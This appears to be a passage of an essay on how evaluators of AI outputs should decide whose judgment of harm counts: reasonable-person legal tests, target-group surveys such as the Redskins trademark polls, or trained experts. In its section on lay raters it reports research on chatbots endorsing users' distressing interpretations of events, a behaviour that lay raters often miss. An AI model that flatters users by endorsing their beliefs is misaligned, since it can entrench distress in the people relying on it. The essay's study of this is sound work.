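Getty had not properly set out this part of its case before trial, which counted against it. Smith also found the first route unrealistic, since anyone able to run the downloaded model could download it without help, and everyone else could use DreamStudio. She had more difficulty with the second route, and accepted that people often share the images they generate. But the legal test concerns the "realistic and representative" way in which consumers encounter a sign. Users don't want a watermark across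 their picture and would normally try to remove it or discard the image. The only evidence of sharing came from people pointing out the watermark as an oddity, mostly on Reddit to others who understood where it came from.

This finding concerned unwanted watermarks. English law counts onlookers in other cases, such as a person who notices a mark on something a friend is wearing. People often make a convincing cloned voice to send to someone else, unlike a picture spoiled by a watermark. An evaluator who follows Smith's reasoning should therefore include recipients when testing cloned voices, even though she excluded them when considering watermarks.

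Stability wanted to challenge Smith's account of the average consumer, but she refused it permission to appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a ruling of 16 December. Stability had argued that people about to discard a spoiled image don't look at the watermark as consumers, and that it would be illogical for them to treat the watermark as a message about the image's commercial origin. Smith replied that Stability had no evidence for the first point, and that the second attributed too much sophistication and analysis to the average consumer.

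She did let Getty appeal on copyright. Getty was due to put that claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns whether an AI model can be an "infringing copy", which doesn't depend on what consumers believe.

### Reasonable people in other rules

Several other rules that cover AI outputs name a perceiver, and small differences in wording change who counts.

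The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images, including AI-made ones, without the consent of the person shown. An AI-made image is a "digital forgery" under the Act if, "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", it is indistinguishable from an authentic one. A crude fake that no reasonable person would mistake for a photograph falls outside the definition, however much it distresses the person shown.

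The EU's AI Act has two standards for whose perception counts. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as content that resembles real people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". "A person" is unqualified, so read literally, one gullible viewer would be enough, although a court might well read in a requirement of reasonableness. Article 50, which under the Act's timetable applies from August 2026, is more specific. Developers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard close to the average consumer in trade mark law.

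California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if "a reasonable person" using it would be misled into thinking it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them the chatbot is artificial in any case.

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, considers a claim from the perspective of "a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances". A company isn't liable for every odd misreading. The FTC gives the example of the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. If a practice mainly targets or affects a particular group, the FTC asks what a reasonable member of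 that group would think. One of its examples is terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims about cures.

Suppose adults quickly recognise a companion chatbot as software, but many eleven-year-olds think it is a person. SB 243's general rule would not require a notice, but its rule for known minors would. Article 50 probably requires none if the developer built the chatbot for adults. If the developer also intended it for children, the Act's preamble calls for taking their characteristics into account. If the company aimed its claims at children, the FTC would ask what a reasonable child would think. So whether the children's reactions count can depend on what the company knew or intended. These rules are most likely to miss children who use a general-purpose chatbot without revealing their age.

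### Survey respondents who misjudge the law

A dispute over a dog toy shows how a survey can record something other than deception. VIP Products sells Bad Spaniels, a squeaky toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, with "The Old No. 2 On Your Tennessee Carpet" in place of "Old No. 7". Jack Daniel's said the toy misled people about who was responsible for it, and produced a survey in which 29% of potential purchasers were likely to be confused. The trademark lawyer J. Michael Keyes (2025) recounts in *Jack Daniel's Remand, Part I* that the trial court gave this survey "prevailing weight" in 2018 and found infringement.

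In *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that VIP's dog toy deserved no special free-speech protection from the infringement claim, because VIP was using the disputed features as trademarks. The Court sent the question of consumer confusion back to the lower courts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote separately that she suspected some survey respondents believe every parody needs the brand owner's permission. She cited one respondent who was sure the toy company "had to get" permission and another who thought Jack Daniel's would "hold the patent" and that the toy's maker would have to ask.

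The toy itself may not have misled either respondent. They may have noticed the joke and then applied a rule that they wrongly thought existed. Sotomayor warned that relying on such answers would give rich brands "an effective veto over mockery". According to JD Supra's *Supreme Court Vacates and Remands the Lower Court's Ruling in Jack Daniel's*, she also asked courts to watch for surveys that "artificially prompt such confusion about the law or fail to sufficiently control for it".

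Relying on surveys of public perception can also be circular. If enough people believe that parodies need a licence, surveys will show confusion about licensing. Courts that rely on those surveys will then require licences, which makes the belief true. A judge applying a reasonable-person standard can avoid this by deciding that a reasonable person doesn't hold that belief.

When the case returned to the trial court in January 2025, the same judge gave the same survey "little weight" and found that confusion was unlikely. He thought the survey might not have accounted for the toy being a parody. According to AIPPI's *Trademarks, Parody, and the First Amendment*, he counted the toy's similarity to the bottle in VIP's favour, because a parody has to resemble its target.

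Keyes sees compelling arguments against discounting the survey, and the evidence for discounting it seems weak, because two answers don't show how many of the confused respondents were reasoning about permission. AIPPI describes 29% as almost double the level that courts usually treat as meaningful, so the figure would fall to that level only if nearly half of the confused respondents had made this mistake. Sotomayor's concern is a good reason to read respondents' explanations and count how many depend on a belief about the law.

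An AI evaluator can easily check whether raters are responding to a voice or to their beliefs about the law by asking them to explain their answers. If a rater thinks David Greene approved a synthetic voice, "That's him, I'd know him anywhere" is evidence about the voice, while "They can't use somebody's voice without asking" is evidence about what the rater thinks the law requires. A control that evokes Greene in some other way, such as a script that jokes about him in a voice unlike his, can also help. Raters who think any use of a celebrity needs permission should say that he approved the control too, so subtracting the control's rate from the synthetic voice's rate will exclude them.

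Smith's finding in the Getty case is hard to reconcile with Sotomayor's warning. Smith thought DreamStudio users would assume that some licence existed, because they would not expect a major corporation to let others use its assets and signs without permission. The two dog-toy respondents reasoned in much the same way, but the London court treated that reasoning as confusion. The difference may be that people have an interest in being free to mock a whiskey brand, whereas nobody benefits from a stray watermark. If so, the two courts disagreed about which mistakes should matter, a question a survey could not have settled.

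The last appeal over the toy concerned a separate claim, that it harmed the whiskey's reputation by associating it with dog excrement. In August 2026, the federal appeals court ruled for VIP in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* (Judge Milan Smith, 2026). A shopper sees all the toy's jokes at once, but the court first had to decide which ones the statute allowed it to count. Jack Daniel's had proved that its name and registered packaging design were famous, but not "Old No. 7", so the court couldn't treat "Old No. 2" as a mark that damaged a famous one. It also disregarded "43% POO BY VOL." as a mark, because the alcohol statement it parodied wasn't a trademark. The court then found too little evidence that the name Bad Spaniels or the toy's design was likely to damage the brand's reputation.

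### Whose common sense?

Without a survey, a judge who decides what a reasonable person would think may just be reporting their own view. In the Getty case, the evidence that skilled users were confused about licensing included one message from October 2022, whose author seemed to think Getty might have licensed its pictures. For DreamStudio users, Smith relied on what she called the "natural assumption" that a company in Stability's position would have some arrangement with Getty. Another judge could have assumed the opposite, that people who hear about AI companies copying pictures from the internet would expect no licence. Some Reddit users quoted in the case seem to have thought that.

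A survey could have tested both assumptions. Appeals do much less to correct this sort of judgment. When Stability argued that the October 2022 message could be read differently, Smith replied that it was not enough that another judge might have taken a different view. Stability had to show that no reasonable judge could have read the message as she did. That rule is sensible for ending lawsuits, but it lets two judges reach opposite conclusions on the same evidence and both rulings stand.

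Smith used the Reddit discussions as evidence of what skilled users understood, and she rejected unsupported claims from both sides. She excluded the fourth class, people who are merely shown an image, partly for lack of evidence, though she noted that a claim of likely confusion can succeed without it. Getty had to prove that this class was realistic, but once a class was included, Smith could herself decide much of what its members would think.

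According to the Lidl ruling, courts use the average consumer partly so that judges can decide cases "so far as possible without the need for evidence", which saves the parties money and promotes consistency. An AI developer with thousands of outputs and easy access to raters has less reason to do without evidence. It can write down in advance what its reasonable person knows and how carefully they look, and have several assessors apply the description separately. If the assessors often disagree, the description leaves much to individual judgment, and the harm rate depends on who applied it. The developer can also select a panel of real people who match the description and check whether they react as the assessors predicted.

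### Careless and vulnerable people

A reasonable-person standard can leave out most of the victims. Suppose scammers make a million calls using a cloned voice. Of the people who answer, 60% are reasonably careful, and the voice fools 20% of them. Another 30% are careless, drunk or half asleep, and it fools 80% of them. The remaining 10% are specialists, and it fools none of them.

The share of all recipients who are fooled is 0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 0% = 36%, or 360,000 people. An evaluator who counts only the reasonably careful would report 20%, which leaves out the 240,000 people, two-thirds of all victims, who were fooled while they were careless, drunk or half asleep. If the scammers called at three in the morning to catch more people half asleep, the reported rate still wouldn't rise.

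A reasonable person standard can accommodate vulnerable people more easily than careless ones. The law can fairly expect an adult to check carefully, but it can't expect an eleven-year-old to have an adult's experience. The FTC allows for this by imagining a reasonable member of the affected group. That approach would also cover the teenager recovering from anorexia in Kempermann and colleagues' study of AI advice, who could follow a diet plan with perfect care and still be harmed. But the evaluator has to know that such people are in the audience and decide which differences define a group. Age and illness are obvious candidates. Tiredness at the end of a night shift is harder to classify, though it can make someone just as easy to fool.

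Leaving out careless people makes most sense when it protects something legitimate. Trade mark courts leave them out to give competitors room to trade, and Sotomayor wanted to leave room for parody. A scam call has no such value to weigh against the harm, so if scammers could easily misuse a voice model, an evaluator should count everyone the voice fools, including people who could have been more careful.

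## The case for asking the people depicted or targeted

Neither a survey of Brazilian viewers nor a judge's idea of a reasonable viewer would include DeAndrea Salvador, although it was her talk that, she says, the Whirlpool video altered. Some outputs do most of their harm to their target group, the people they depict, imitate or are about. The argument for asking these people has three premises:

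1. People who bear a harm know more about it than anyone else.
2. They are often a small minority, both of the public and of the people who rate AI outputs.
3. An average over everybody gives a small minority little weight, so it can hide a harm that falls mainly on them.

An evaluator who wants to measure such a harm should therefore ask the target group and calculate its rate separately.

The third premise is that a small group's objections barely change the result for the public as a whole. If a group makes up 2% of the public, and 80% of its members find an output demeaning, compared with 5% of everyone else, the public's rate is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.5%. If nobody in the group objected, it would be 4.9%. The group's objections add only 1.6 percentage points, less than the margin of error in a survey of 400 people.

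The second premise depends on who is in the rater pool. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowdworkers, who are mostly younger. If crowdworkers decided by majority vote what counts as an insult to older people, hardly any older people would be voting.

The first premise needs the most defence, because people use it to support two different claims.

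### Knowledge and authority

One argument is that members of a target group have knowledge that helps them detect harms other people miss. Salvador, for instance, knows what she said in her TED Talk. But the person depicted doesn't always know best. David Greene learned of the NotebookLM voice from friends, and people are often poor judges of their own recorded voices because they normally hear themselves partly through the bones of the skull. Greene's friends may be better than he is at judging whether a clone sounds like him.

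An evaluator can test whether members of the group depicted or targeted notice things that outsiders miss. Members and outsiders rate the same outputs and explain their ratings. The outsiders then read the members' explanations and rate the outputs again. If the outsiders change their minds, the members had probably noticed something that other people can learn to notice. If they don't, the two groups may be weighing the same facts differently.

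The other claim is that the group should have the authority to decide whether an output counts as harmful, even if outsiders know everything the group knows and still disagree. The usual argument is that it would be unfair for people unaffected by an output to declare it acceptable, and studies of who detects which harms can't establish that.

If the group's verdict is binding, it can also clear an output, and outsiders who think the output is vile have to drop their objection when most of the group isn't bothered. Many people who want target groups to have the last word would balk at this and prefer a weaker rule, under which the group can condemn an output but can't clear it. A long dispute over the name of the Washington Redskins, an American football team, tested both positions.

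### Disparaging the group, or scandalising the public

American trademark law used to bar the registration of marks that were "scandalous" or that "may disparage" people, institutions, beliefs or national symbols. In 1992, Suzan Shown Harjo and six other Native Americans asked the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board to cancel six of the Washington Redskins' registrations on both grounds. In *Harjo v. Pro-Football, Inc* (Walters, 1999), the Board judged each ground by the views of a different group.

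The Board used a different test for each charge. To decide whether the marks were scandalous, it asked whether a "substantial composite of the general public" would find them shocking, because scandal is a reaction of society as a whole. Disparagement is aimed at somebody, so there it asked whether a substantial composite of the group referred to would think the marks disparaged them. A substantial composite need not be a majority. The group also did not have to prove that anyone meant to insult it, because the statute covered marks that "may" disparage.

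Two earlier tobacco cases that Walters cites show how an outsider could guess wrong. A 1959 decision found that cigarettes named Senussi, after a Muslim group that forbids smoking them, were an affront to the group's members. A 1963 decision found that a cigar mark picturing an Amish man smoking a cigar didn't disparage the Amish, on evidence that nothing in Amish teaching forbade tobacco and at least 75% of Amish men smoked cigars or chewed tobacco. An outsider might expect a strict Christian sect to object as much as the Senussi did.

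### What the survey in *Harjo* found

Harjo's side commissioned a telephone survey from Ivan Ross, a market researcher. In 1996, interviewers read seven words for Native Americans to 301 members of the general public and 358 Native Americans, and asked whether each word was offensive to them.

| Word | General public | Native Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Injun | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Redskin | 46.2% | 36.6% |
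| Squaw | 36.2% | 47.2% |
| Buck | 36.5% | 27.7% |
| Brave | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Indian | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Native American | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A survey of the public would have understated the target group's objections to "squaw" by 11 percentage points, which supports asking the group directly. For "redskin", however, the public was more offended than the group, by almost 10 points. Asking the target group can therefore lower a harm rate as well as raise it, so an evaluator who wants only the highest number has no reason to prefer the group.

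The Board found that the marks might disparage Native Americans and ordered their cancellation. It treated 36.6% as significant, although it was less than half, and relied on the record as a whole, including dictionaries, historical writing and decades of protest. But it refused to find the marks scandalous, because the public had accepted the team's name for so long. The result therefore depended on which population's views the Board considered, though the comparison isn't clean, since scandal also required a stronger reaction. The Board thought that much of the public found the word derogatory without being shocked by it.

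The team went to federal court and won. Kollar-Kotelly (2003), in *Pro-Football, Inc. v. Harjo*, accepted the Board's test but held that the evidence didn't meet it. The survey measured views of the word in 1996, but the legal question was what Native Americans thought of the team's marks when the government registered them, between 1967 and 1990. The team's expert had also objected that the Native American sample covered only twelve states and left out many people in Alaska and Hawaii. The judge found the Board's reply, that "no survey is perfect", inadequate.

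Kollar-Kotelly found a worse error in how the Board treated the views of Native Americans and the public. The Board held that only Native Americans' views counted, but it inferred those views partly from the public's, reasoning that if much of the public thinks a word is derogatory, Native Americans probably do too. She pointed out that the survey itself showed the two groups disagreeing. Someone evaluating AI outputs with a thousand ratings from the public and twenty from the group concerned would be tempted to take the same shortcut.

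The judge also held that Harjo's side had waited too long to sue. An appeals court ended the case for that reason in 2009, according to the trademark lawyer Morgan Smith's *Divided TTAB Panel Cancels Six REDSKINS Trademarks on Disparagement Grounds* (2014).

### A resolution in place of a survey

A second group of Native Americans brought the same challenge, and in 2014 the Board cancelled the registrations again. This time it relied mainly on a 1993 resolution against the name by the National Congress of American Indians, a federation of tribes and individuals. According to the law journal NYU JIPEL, the Board reasoned that the organisation represented about 30% of Native Americans, so at least that share found the name disparaging, and that this was a substantial composite.

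This treats a vote by representatives as though everyone they represent had voted the same way. There is some reason to think leaders differ from members. *Offensiveness of Native American Names, Mascots, and Logos in Sports* surveyed 208 leaders of the same organisation and 484 randomly chosen American adults, and found the leaders more offended by teams' use of Native American imagery. In Ross's survey, ordinary Native Americans were less offended by "redskin" than the public was. The questions differed, so both results can be right, but they are a reason not to ask an advocacy group's board to rate outputs and then report the result as the community's view.

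The Supreme Court then struck down the bar on disparaging trademarks in *Matal v. Tam* (2017). The case concerned The Slants, an Asian American rock band whose founder, Simon Tam, chose the name to reclaim a slur. The government had refused to register the trademark because it considered the name disparaging to people of Asian descent. The Court held that refusing a trademark for giving offence discriminates against a viewpoint and so violates the First Amendment. Two years later it struck down the bar on scandalous trademarks on similar grounds.

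Under *Tam*, the government can't refuse to register a trademark because a group finds it offensive, however well somebody has surveyed the group. The ruling limits the government's authority but doesn't affect the claim about knowledge. Because the First Amendment restrains governments, a private AI developer can still let a target group's verdict decide what its model produces.

### From 9% to 49%

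Meanwhile, pollsters had begun asking Native Americans directly about the team's name. In the first large poll, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Indians Say Name of Washington "Redskins" Is Acceptable* (2004), they asked "do you find that name offensive or doesn't it bother you?" The Washington Post (2016) repeated the question and got the same result. *Unpacking the Mascot Debate* (Fryberg, Eason and colleagues, 2020) reported a very different result. The table compares these polls with Ross's survey.

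| Date | Native American respondents | How the pollsters reached them | What they asked about | Found it offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 358 | Random phone sample within states with many Native Americans | The word, used for Native Americans | 36.6% |
| 2003–04 | 768 | Random phone sample of 65,047 adults, without Alaska and Hawaii | The team's name, with two possible answers | 9% |
| 2015–16 | 504 | Random phone sample, landline and mobile | The same | 9% |
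| 2020 (published) | More than 1,000 | Online survey platform | The team's name, on a scale of agreement | 49% |

The Western Journal, a conservative news site, reports that the 2020 survey recruited respondents online through Qualtrics. The other details of the survey come from WTOP's *Study* (2020), which reports that 38% of respondents weren't bothered by the name.

Sampling error can't explain a gap of 40 percentage points. The margins of error were 2 points for the 2004 poll and 5.5 for the 2016 one. A change in attitudes is also unlikely to explain most of it, since the rate held at 9% for twelve years and would have had to jump fivefold in the next four.

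Some of the difference comes from the questions. The Washington Post also asked whether respondents would be offended if a non-Native person called them a "Redskin", and 17% said yes. Of the 340 respondents it asked whether the word was disrespectful in general, 21% said yes. So taking the football team out of the question roughly doubled the rate among much the same people. The answer options probably matter too. Someone who mildly dislikes the name has to choose between "offensive" and "doesn't bother me" on the phone, but can choose "agree" rather than "strongly agree" on a scale.

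Critics also questioned who the respondents were. ICT, a Native American news outlet, described the 2004 respondents as people the pollsters "claimed were Native American". All four surveys relied at least partly on self-identification, and only 44% of the Post's respondents said they were enrolled in a tribe. But the inclusion of unenrolled respondents can't by itself explain why only 9% found the name offensive. Even if everyone in that 9% was enrolled, the rate among enrolled members would be 9/44, or about 20%.

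Involvement in Native American life seems to make a bigger difference. In the 2020 survey, 67% of those who often took part in tribal and cultural practices found the team's name offensive, according to the University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants* (2020). The exact question behind this figure is uncertain, because the University of California, Berkeley, whose researchers worked on the same study, described the 67% as people insulted by "caricatures of Native American culture" in a release quoted by The Washington Times (2020). If the online sample included a larger share of these people than the phone samples did, its overall rate would be higher even if everyone answered the same way online and by phone.

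How people were recruited and questioned may have affected the results. Some people are reluctant to complain to a stranger on the phone, and some who join online panels have stronger opinions than those who don't. ICT's *Clear data natives are deeply insulted by Washington's NFL team* mentions a 2019 web survey in which 68% of 500 self-identified Native Americans weren't offended, a figure between those of the phone polls and the 2020 survey. The 2020 survey differed from the phone polls in recruitment, setting and answer options, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap in results.

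Ross's survey and the 2020 one would show a substantial composite by the Board's rough standard of 30%, while the two phone polls would fall far short. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'Redskins' question in 2004 Annenberg study cited anew in controversy* recounts that the team's owner, Daniel Snyder, cited the 2004 poll as key evidence for keeping the name, using the target group's authority to defend it. Stephanie Fryberg, a member of the Tulalip Tribes, objected that people often use such polls to silence Native Americans. The team changed its name in 2020.

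An evaluator who decides to ask the target group still has other decisions to make, because the rate ranged from 9% to 49% even when the population was nominally the same.

### Bringing the target group into AI evaluation

AI researchers met the problem while building systems to detect hate speech. The standard method was to label each text by majority vote, although raters often disagree. *HateXplain*, a hate-speech dataset cited in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), has an agreement score of 46%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. A low score could mean that the majority is overruling a target group, but it could also mean that the raters were careless or the text was ambiguous.

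*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) was an early attempt to separate the target group's view from ordinary disagreement among raters. Its system predicts which group a text might target and how offensive each rater would find it, then combines the two to estimate how offensive members of the target group would find the text. Compared with a system that didn't model individuals, it was 22% better at predicting both individual ratings and the target group's combined ratings, and 33% better at predicting how much raters would disagree.

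The improvement supports part of the claim about knowledge, because it shows that a rater's identity carries information about the rating that a majority vote discards. It doesn't show that the target group is right when it disagrees, although the paper's title suggests that it is. That conclusion requires either independent evidence of harm or the claim about authority.

Researchers have since extended the argument to safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They recommend that every benchmark state whether its definition of harm reflects the values of experts, written policies or affected communities. They also want designers to ask affected communities whether the test scenarios match the harms they experience.

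Proponents of asking the people depicted or targeted argue that benchmarks measure harm only indirectly. Designers write prompts based on an idea of harm, collect the model's responses and score them, and each step can make the result a less accurate measure of what happens to people. Someone who has experienced the harm can notice that a scenario is unrealistic or that an important one is missing. Yu and colleagues add that when demographic groups rate the same outputs differently, a majority vote can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it.

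This argument rests mainly on what the community knows, and it's a good one because the community can help write the test scenarios before anyone rates the outputs. Even a perfectly representative panel can't object to a scenario that nobody wrote. But Yu and colleagues illustrate this benefit with examples and don't measure it. Their own trial benchmark, on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, also shows how easily the community can be left out of the rating. An LLM judge scored the responses, and the researchers compared 30 of its ratings with expert judgments. The two agreed exactly on 77%, and disagreed mostly when the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words. Teenagers might be good at catching such meanings in each other's messages, but they weren't the raters.

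### Who belongs, and what if they disagree

The Board decided who belonged to a referenced group case by case. For an insult to a university, it suggested students, staff and alumni. AI evaluators face harder choices. If a model writes a joke about people who use wheelchairs, the group could be wheelchair users or disabled people in general. Choosing the larger group is easier, but it repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, because wheelchair users are a minority of disabled people and their reaction can be lost in the average. The better default is the narrowest group the output singles out. If membership is disputed, as with tribal enrolment, the evaluator can record each rater's status and calculate the rate with and without the disputed members.

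Members of the group depicted or targeted will still disagree with each other, as The Slants did with other Asian Americans who disliked the band's name. A rule like the Board's, which counts an output as harmful if perhaps 30% of the group objects, lets a sizeable minority's objections count without requiring unanimity.

A rule that fails an output when at least 30% of raters from the depicted or targeted group object needs a reasonably large panel. Suppose 20% of the group would object to an output, so it should pass. With ten randomly chosen raters, there is a 32% chance that three or more object and the output fails. With fifty, the chance that fifteen or more object is 6%. An evaluator who can find only ten members of a group should probably treat their objections as leads to investigate, not as an estimate of how much of the group would object.

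### Unusually sensitive members

If a single objection were enough, almost any output about a group would count as harmful. The Board's test avoids this. Some of the petitioners testified that the portrait of a Native American in two of the marks was a stereotype, and that certain feathers had religious significance. The Board found neither the portrait nor the feathers disparaging, because the views of seven people didn't show what a substantial composite of Native Americans thought.

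A control question helps show how many respondents would object to any label. In Ross's survey, 2.8% of Native Americans said that "Native American" was offensive to them. Subtracting this from the 36.6% for "redskin" leaves 33.8 percentage points, so people who would object to any label account for little of the result.

Neither method works when the target is one person, since there is no group to sample. In a 1988 case, the Greyhound bus company said a cartoon of a defecating greyhound disparaged it, and the Board asked what "a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities" would find offensive. Walters thought this might be the right standard for individuals as well as companies. Applied to AI, it would let Salvador establish what she did and didn't say, but someone else would judge whether the change was offensive. This division seems sensible because she knows the facts far better than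 anyone else, and a developer can't let every public figure veto unflattering satire.

### The burden on those asked

Members of small groups are hard to find. The 2004 pollsters interviewed 65,047 people over almost a year to find 768 Native Americans. If every developer wants fifty raters from every group for every model, the same few people will repeatedly be asked to read insults about themselves. The work is unpleasant, and those willing to keep doing it may become unrepresentative of their group.

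Evaluators can reduce the burden by showing people only outputs that concern them. If 200 of the 10,000 outputs in a test set mention a particular group, collecting fifty ratings for each of those 200 would take 10,000 judgments, compared with 500,000 for the whole set. Two hundred members of the group could share the work by rating fifty outputs each. A system like that of Fleisig and colleagues could shorten the list further by selecting the texts on which the group is most likely to disagree with everyone else, provided that real members then judge them.

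Even so, Yu and colleagues put community involvement in their highest category of effort, whereas stating whose values a benchmark uses is in the lowest. They call for shared databases and networks of communities, and concede that poorer research groups could fall further behind if they lack the resources to take part.

### Outputs that target several groups

Some outputs insult more than one group, and some insult people for belonging to two groups at once. If a joke is about Black women, pooling ratings from Black men and white women would leave out the people it targets. The narrowest-group rule is still right here, since it selects Black women as the raters, but it makes raters even harder to find.

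When the groups are separate, an evaluator could fail an output if any one of them objects strongly enough. But each additional group makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five panels has a 6% chance of wrongly failing an output, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly fails it is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. Larger panels or a stricter threshold would lower that chance.

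The hardest cases arise when the groups want opposite things. If a model draws a disputed border, people on one side may find the map insulting, and people on the other may find any alternative just as bad. Both groups can contribute knowledge by explaining what each line means to them, but they can't both have the final say, so someone outside the two groups will have to decide what the model should draw.

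## The case for trained experts

The main argument for using trained experts is that they can recognise harms that neither the audience nor the people depicted would notice. A trained outsider can also seem the natural person to settle a dispute between two groups that want opposite things from an output.

Evaluators use the word "expert" for two kinds of rater. Subject experts, such as doctors and psychotherapists, know things about the world that most people don't. Policy raters are people whom a company or research project has trained to apply its written definition of an unsafe output. Rewriting that definition can change a policy rater's correct answer, but it wouldn't change a doctor's view of whether a dose of paracetamol is dangerous.

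The argument for subject experts is strongest when a harm depends on the victim not noticing it. People who can tell that medical advice is dangerous mostly won't follow it, so the people it hurts will tend to be those who thought it was safe. Their ratings of the advice would understate the harm. A clinician who has treated anorexia would be a better judge of the diet plan in Kempermann and colleagues' study than the teenager it might harm.

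The main argument for policy raters is consistency. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's needs the standard to stay the same. If each rater applies a personal idea of what is offensive, replacing raters can change the measured harm rate. Written rules also let an outsider check a verdict against the rule behind it.

### What lay raters missed

The best evidence that experts notice more comes from research on emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a chatbot can respond to someone who is upset. Suppose a friend cancels dinner and the user decides she hates him. The chatbot can soothe him ("That sounds hurtful"), reframe the event ("Could she have been exhausted?") or endorse his interpretation ("She clearly doesn't respect you"). Chi and colleagues worry that endorsement can entrench a distressing belief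 while sounding as kind as comfort.

One study had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. According to two LLM judges, both roles made the replies more soothing. But compared with replies given without a role, the friend-style replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist-style replies endorsed less and reframed more. Friend-style replies agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than therapist-style ones.

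To find out whether people would notice, Chi and colleagues recruited two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme and 94 American adults from a crowdwork site. The trained raters each coded 60 replies. Each lay rater read one post and its three replies, without knowing that an AI had written the replies, and about three lay raters judged each reply. Everyone used the same checklist, reworded for the lay raters. It divided endorsement into three behaviours: agreeing with the user's explanation of events, agreeing with the user's moral judgment of other people, and intensifying the emotion.

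Sensitivity is the share of instances of a behaviour that raters catch, and specificity is the share of cases without the behaviour that they correctly leave unmarked. Chi and colleagues counted a behaviour as present or absent only when both trained raters agreed. By that standard, there were 30 instances of endorsement, with up to three possible in a single reply. The lay raters caught 18 of them by majority vote, a sensitivity of 60%.

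| Behaviour | Sensitivity of lay majority | Specificity of lay majority | Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 0.80 |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 0.69 |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 0.40 |

With only 30 instances, the true sensitivity for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Suppose it is 60%, specificity is 86%, and a model endorses the user's view in 20% of its replies. The lay majority would correctly mark 0.6 × 20% = 12% of all replies and wrongly mark 0.14 × 80% = 11.2%. The reported harm rate of 23.2% would be close to the true 20%, but almost half of the marked replies would not contain endorsement.

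Lay ratings distort comparisons between models even more. A worse model that endorses in 40% of its replies would have a reported rate of 0.6 × 40% + 0.14 × 60% = 32.4%. The real gap between the two models is 20 percentage points, but lay raters would report about 9. A developer that knew both error rates could recover the real rate by subtracting 14 percentage points from the reported rate and dividing by 0.46, which is 0.60 + 0.86 − 1. But it would first need experts to judge a sample of replies to learn those error rates, and it still wouldn't know which of the other replies the lay raters had got wrong.

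The lay raters' general impressions were even less informative. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated friend-style replies 2.87 for helpfulness on average and therapist-style replies 2.78. They noticed some difference between the roles, since they guessed the chatbot's role correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A developer training a model on these helpfulness ratings would have no reason to prefer the therapist's restraint.

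The trained raters are an unreliable standard for endorsement, however. Their kappa of 0.40 is modest on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and another pair of clinicians might have confirmed a different 30 instances. The average lay score for endorsement also agreed with the average expert score at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. Averaging cancels out some individual errors, which makes the lay raters look better, but the result hardly suggests a large gap between the groups.

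The study's title refers to users, but its lay raters were reading replies to strangers. Real users may be worse at spotting endorsement, because a reply that agrees with them can just seem correct. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off, and they accept that it can be appropriate, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. So the study is decent evidence that training helps people detect endorsement, but it doesn't establish how often endorsement is harmful.

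A smaller medical study had a similar result. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions that people had posted on a Reddit medical forum. Five physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. Ten lay raters thought all three were about equally good. The two panels may have differed because they answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy and harm, while the lay raters rated how understandable, actionable and trustworthy the answers were. It is still worrying that lay raters trusted the models almost equally when physicians thought the models differed in safety.

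### Reserving safety for clinicians

Google divided the work this way when it evaluated an experimental chatbot for users of Fitbit activity trackers. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how 18 generalist raters, all with university degrees, judged whether answers were helpful, accurate, relevant and personal. Only a separate group of 15 physicians and scientists, with expertise in fields such as cardiology, sleep medicine and psychology, judged safety.

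The clinical raters had to assume that the user believed the answer and acted on it, then rate the severity and likelihood of any resulting harm. This wording works well because it directs raters to the consequences of the advice, which the user may be unable to foresee, rather than to how convincing it sounds.

Winslow and colleagues excluded generalists because they thought judging safety required specialised knowledge. They didn't report having generalists judge safety, so their evaluation can't show how many dangers a generalist panel would have missed. The clinical panel also included Google employees, who may have judged their own company's product more leniently than outsiders would.

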